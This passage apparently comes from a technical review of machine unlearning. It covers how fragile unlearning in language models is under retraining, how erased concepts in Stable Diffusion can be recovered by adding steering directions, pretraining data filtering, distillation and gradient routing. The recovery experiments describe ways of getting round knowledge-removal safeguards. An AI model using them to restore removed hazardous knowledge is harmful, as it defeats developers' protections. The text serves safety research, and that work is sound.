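Accuracy had collapsed at all three rates, but the distance was far larger in the one model that didn't recover. That model's accuracy on the text it was meant to keep had also fallen to 1.8%. The distance has to be calibrated for each model, since Qwen3-14B recovered almost fully at a distance of 40, while Llama 3 8B Instruct showed no recovery at 34.

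Xu and colleagues came closest to removing unwanted knowledge lastingly with little other damage. They used a version of gradient difference that updates only the weights with the most influence on the unwanted text. In one run on Yi-6B, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8% on the unwanted text and from 65.5% to 51.4% on the rest. Retraining on unrelated text raised accuracy on the unwanted text only to 31.5%. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B, with a smaller initial drop and slightly more recovery.

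They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible", and the word "seemingly" is justified. A loss of 14 points on retained text is not small. The retraining also used no unwanted text, although 10% of that text had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. A harder test would be to retrain on half of the unwanted documents and measure performance on the other half.

### Erased concepts in image generators

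Developers also remove concepts such as nudity, a copyrighted character or an artist's style from image generators. The usual check is whether the concept still appears in images generated from ordinary prompts. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether changing the model's hidden states could bring an erased concept back while the weights and prompt stayed the same.

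They compared pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model's states, they identified features that responded to the concept in the original model and responded less after the erasure. They combined about 30 of these features into one fixed direction, with strengths taken from the original model, and added it to the edited model's states while that model generated new scenes. A random set of features with the same strengths served as a control.

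The study applied six erasure methods to 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator. Erasure worked well enough to test in 67 of the 78 combinations. A combination counted as recovered if the share of images in which an automatic detector found the concept was at least 20 percentage points higher than with the random features, and a statistical test confirmed the difference.

| Type of concept | Recovered |
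|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 26 of 28 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 of 20 |
| Artistic styles | 5 of 19 |
| All | 40 of 67 |

The total of 40 is an optimistic count. Shi and colleagues used two rules for choosing where in the network to add the direction, and counted a combination if either rule succeeded. One rule alone succeeded for 22 combinations, and the other for 37. They also made some choices after seeing test results, and describe the comparison as exploratory. When they fixed the procedure in advance and generated new images of cats, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, against none of 48 with random features. That difference is below their threshold for recovery. In a newer generator, FLUX.1-schnell, a breed of dog was found in 11 of 48 images, against 8 of 48 with random features.

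A detector can also respond to fragments, and some of the images showed cat fur without a cat. When three people judged a sample, 10 of 20 images contained a recognisable cat in the scene the prompt described, compared with 1 of 20 for the control.

A recovery is harder to interpret, because the added direction came from the original model and can produce the concept even if the prompt doesn't mention it. The edited model's picture may therefore come from information in the direction rather than knowledge left in the weights. Still, those weights must be able to turn such a direction into a picture of a cat.

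This is unsurprising given which weights the erasure methods changed. Five of the six changed only the cross-attention weights, which carry information from the prompt into the image, so they removed only the link between the word and the picture. The added direction recovered the concept in 35 of the 54 combinations involving these five methods. The sixth method changed only other weights, and the added direction recovered 5 of its 13 concepts.

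Whether recovery fails also depends on the direction used. For artistic styles, adding the plain difference between average states produced the style in 37% of images, compared with 24% for the selected features. So most of the styles that seemed gone under one intervention were partly recoverable under another.

Erasure also damages concepts that nobody meant to remove. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) measured this damage in Stable Diffusion, using five erasure methods and more than 100 concepts. After erasing "cat", for instance, the researchers prompted the model for images of synonyms such as "kitten", which should also be gone, and of similar animals such as tigers, which should remain. The table shows how often an image classifier recognised the requested concept.

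| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 8.7% | 22.8% |

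UCE hardly affected similar objects, but the erased object still appeared in over 40% of images, and in 68% when the prompt used a synonym. Receler erased its targets most thoroughly but did the most damage to similar artists, whose recognition rate fell from 69.0% to 22.8%. When Amara and colleagues erased one member of a category, such as goldfish, Receler lowered recognition of related members, such as koi, from 92.1% to 36.7%. As in the language models, methods that suppressed the target more thoroughly usually did more harm to similar concepts.

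### Filtering the training data

A developer who trains a new model can keep the knowledge out from the start by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology that could help someone develop a weapon, using the WMDP questions as a harmless stand-in. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

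Their filter has two stages. The first keeps any document that contains fewer than two terms from a list, which is more than 90% of the data. In the second, a small language model trained on expert-labelled examples classifies the remaining documents. This classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the main model, and filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms, 8.42% of the main training data.

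The filtered models scored low on the unwanted biology, with no measurable loss of other abilities. They also withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of related text over 10,000 steps, while methods applied after training had resisted at most a few hundred steps. Any model would eventually learn from this retraining, because it used the unwanted subject matter. The result shows that the filtered models had to learn the material from scratch, whereas a model that has only suppressed it recovers it quickly.

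Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone puts in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A model that reads well enough to be useful can also understand a document on the unwanted topic. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking reduces this problem. This method trains the model after pretraining so that its internal states for harmful text are perpendicular to the original ones. But none of the defences they tested withstood retraining combined with information in the prompt.

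The filter itself takes little compute, but it requires training a model from scratch, so it does not help with a model that already exists. It also depends on recognising the relevant documents in advance.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one's outputs

A method that takes less compute starts with a model that already has the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by showing how little a model's outputs reveal about its weights. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, which they call the oracle, on English alone, so the oracle had no knowledge of Korean to remove. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs nearly matched.

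This model performed as poorly in Korean as the oracle on any test of outputs, but it learned Korean much faster when Lee and colleagues retrained both on it. A new model with random initial weights, trained to imitate the same oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. An arithmetic experiment, in which multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, gave the same result. The two models trained to imitate the oracle must have learned at different speeds because they started from different weights.

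In practice there is no oracle to imitate, so the teacher is an unlearned model. Standard unlearning suppresses the knowledge in the teacher, and a randomly initialised student is then trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs, a process called distillation. Since the student learns only from these outputs, it doesn't acquire knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but never appears in them. In the toy example, a student of the suppressed model is trained only on guesses, so training doesn't push it to store any $m_i$. Models distilled in this way resisted relearning much better than their teachers, in some cases almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

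Distillation also copies the teacher's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher unlearned with RMU kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems, while the best teacher kept 80% accuracy and solved 1.3%. The student distilled from the RMU teacher was correspondingly less robust.

Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

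$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, $\beta$ scales it, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to remove. At $\alpha = 0$ the weights don't change, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ noise replaces them completely. Distillation then repairs the damaged model. More damage removes more of the hidden knowledge but takes longer to repair.

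At its strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the distillation uses unlabelled text. However, even 60% of the computation needed to retrain a large model is a great deal, and the language experiments used models with only 100 million parameters. The method also improved robustness on WMDP, a more realistic test.

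### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Gradient routing is a training method that is meant to control where a network stores knowledge of a subject, so that a developer can later delete that part. Cloud and colleagues introduced it in *Gradient Routing* (2024). Ordinary training passes gradients backwards through the network to compute how each weight should change for each example. Gradient routing multiplies these gradients by numbers that depend on the example, usually 1 or 0. A zero stops the gradient at that point without changing the network's output.

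Suppose a developer reserves some units of an MLP for virology. On virology text, gradients pass only through those units, and on other text they pass everywhere. After training, the developer sets the reserved units to zero. If the knowledge of virology was confined to those units, this removes it, and the rest of the network has already learned to function without having stored it. The developer could also keep the complete version for trusted users, which would give two models from one training run.

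The confinement leaks, for a reason that the gradients make clear. Let an MLP compute $a = f(W_1 h)$ and output $W_2 a$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a} = W_2^\top g, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_2} = g\,a^\top.$$

Setting entries of the first gradient to zero protects the corresponding rows of $W_1$ but does not change the second gradient, so training on virology text still updates $W_2$, including the columns that belong to protected units.

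*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies this leak and two further drawbacks. The original version leaves some layers unmasked, so they can learn from all the text. Blocking a gradient also changes the updates to every weight further back, which disrupts training. The paper's method, SGTM, blocks updates to the protected weights but lets the gradients pass.

In the biology comparison, the original gradient routing method balanced lost and retained knowledge about as well as a weak data filter, but needed more computation. Even if all the virology knowledge were confined to the reserved units, deleting them would not prevent the rest of the network from using virology that appears in its prompt, which is the same gap that O'Brien and colleagues found in filtered models.
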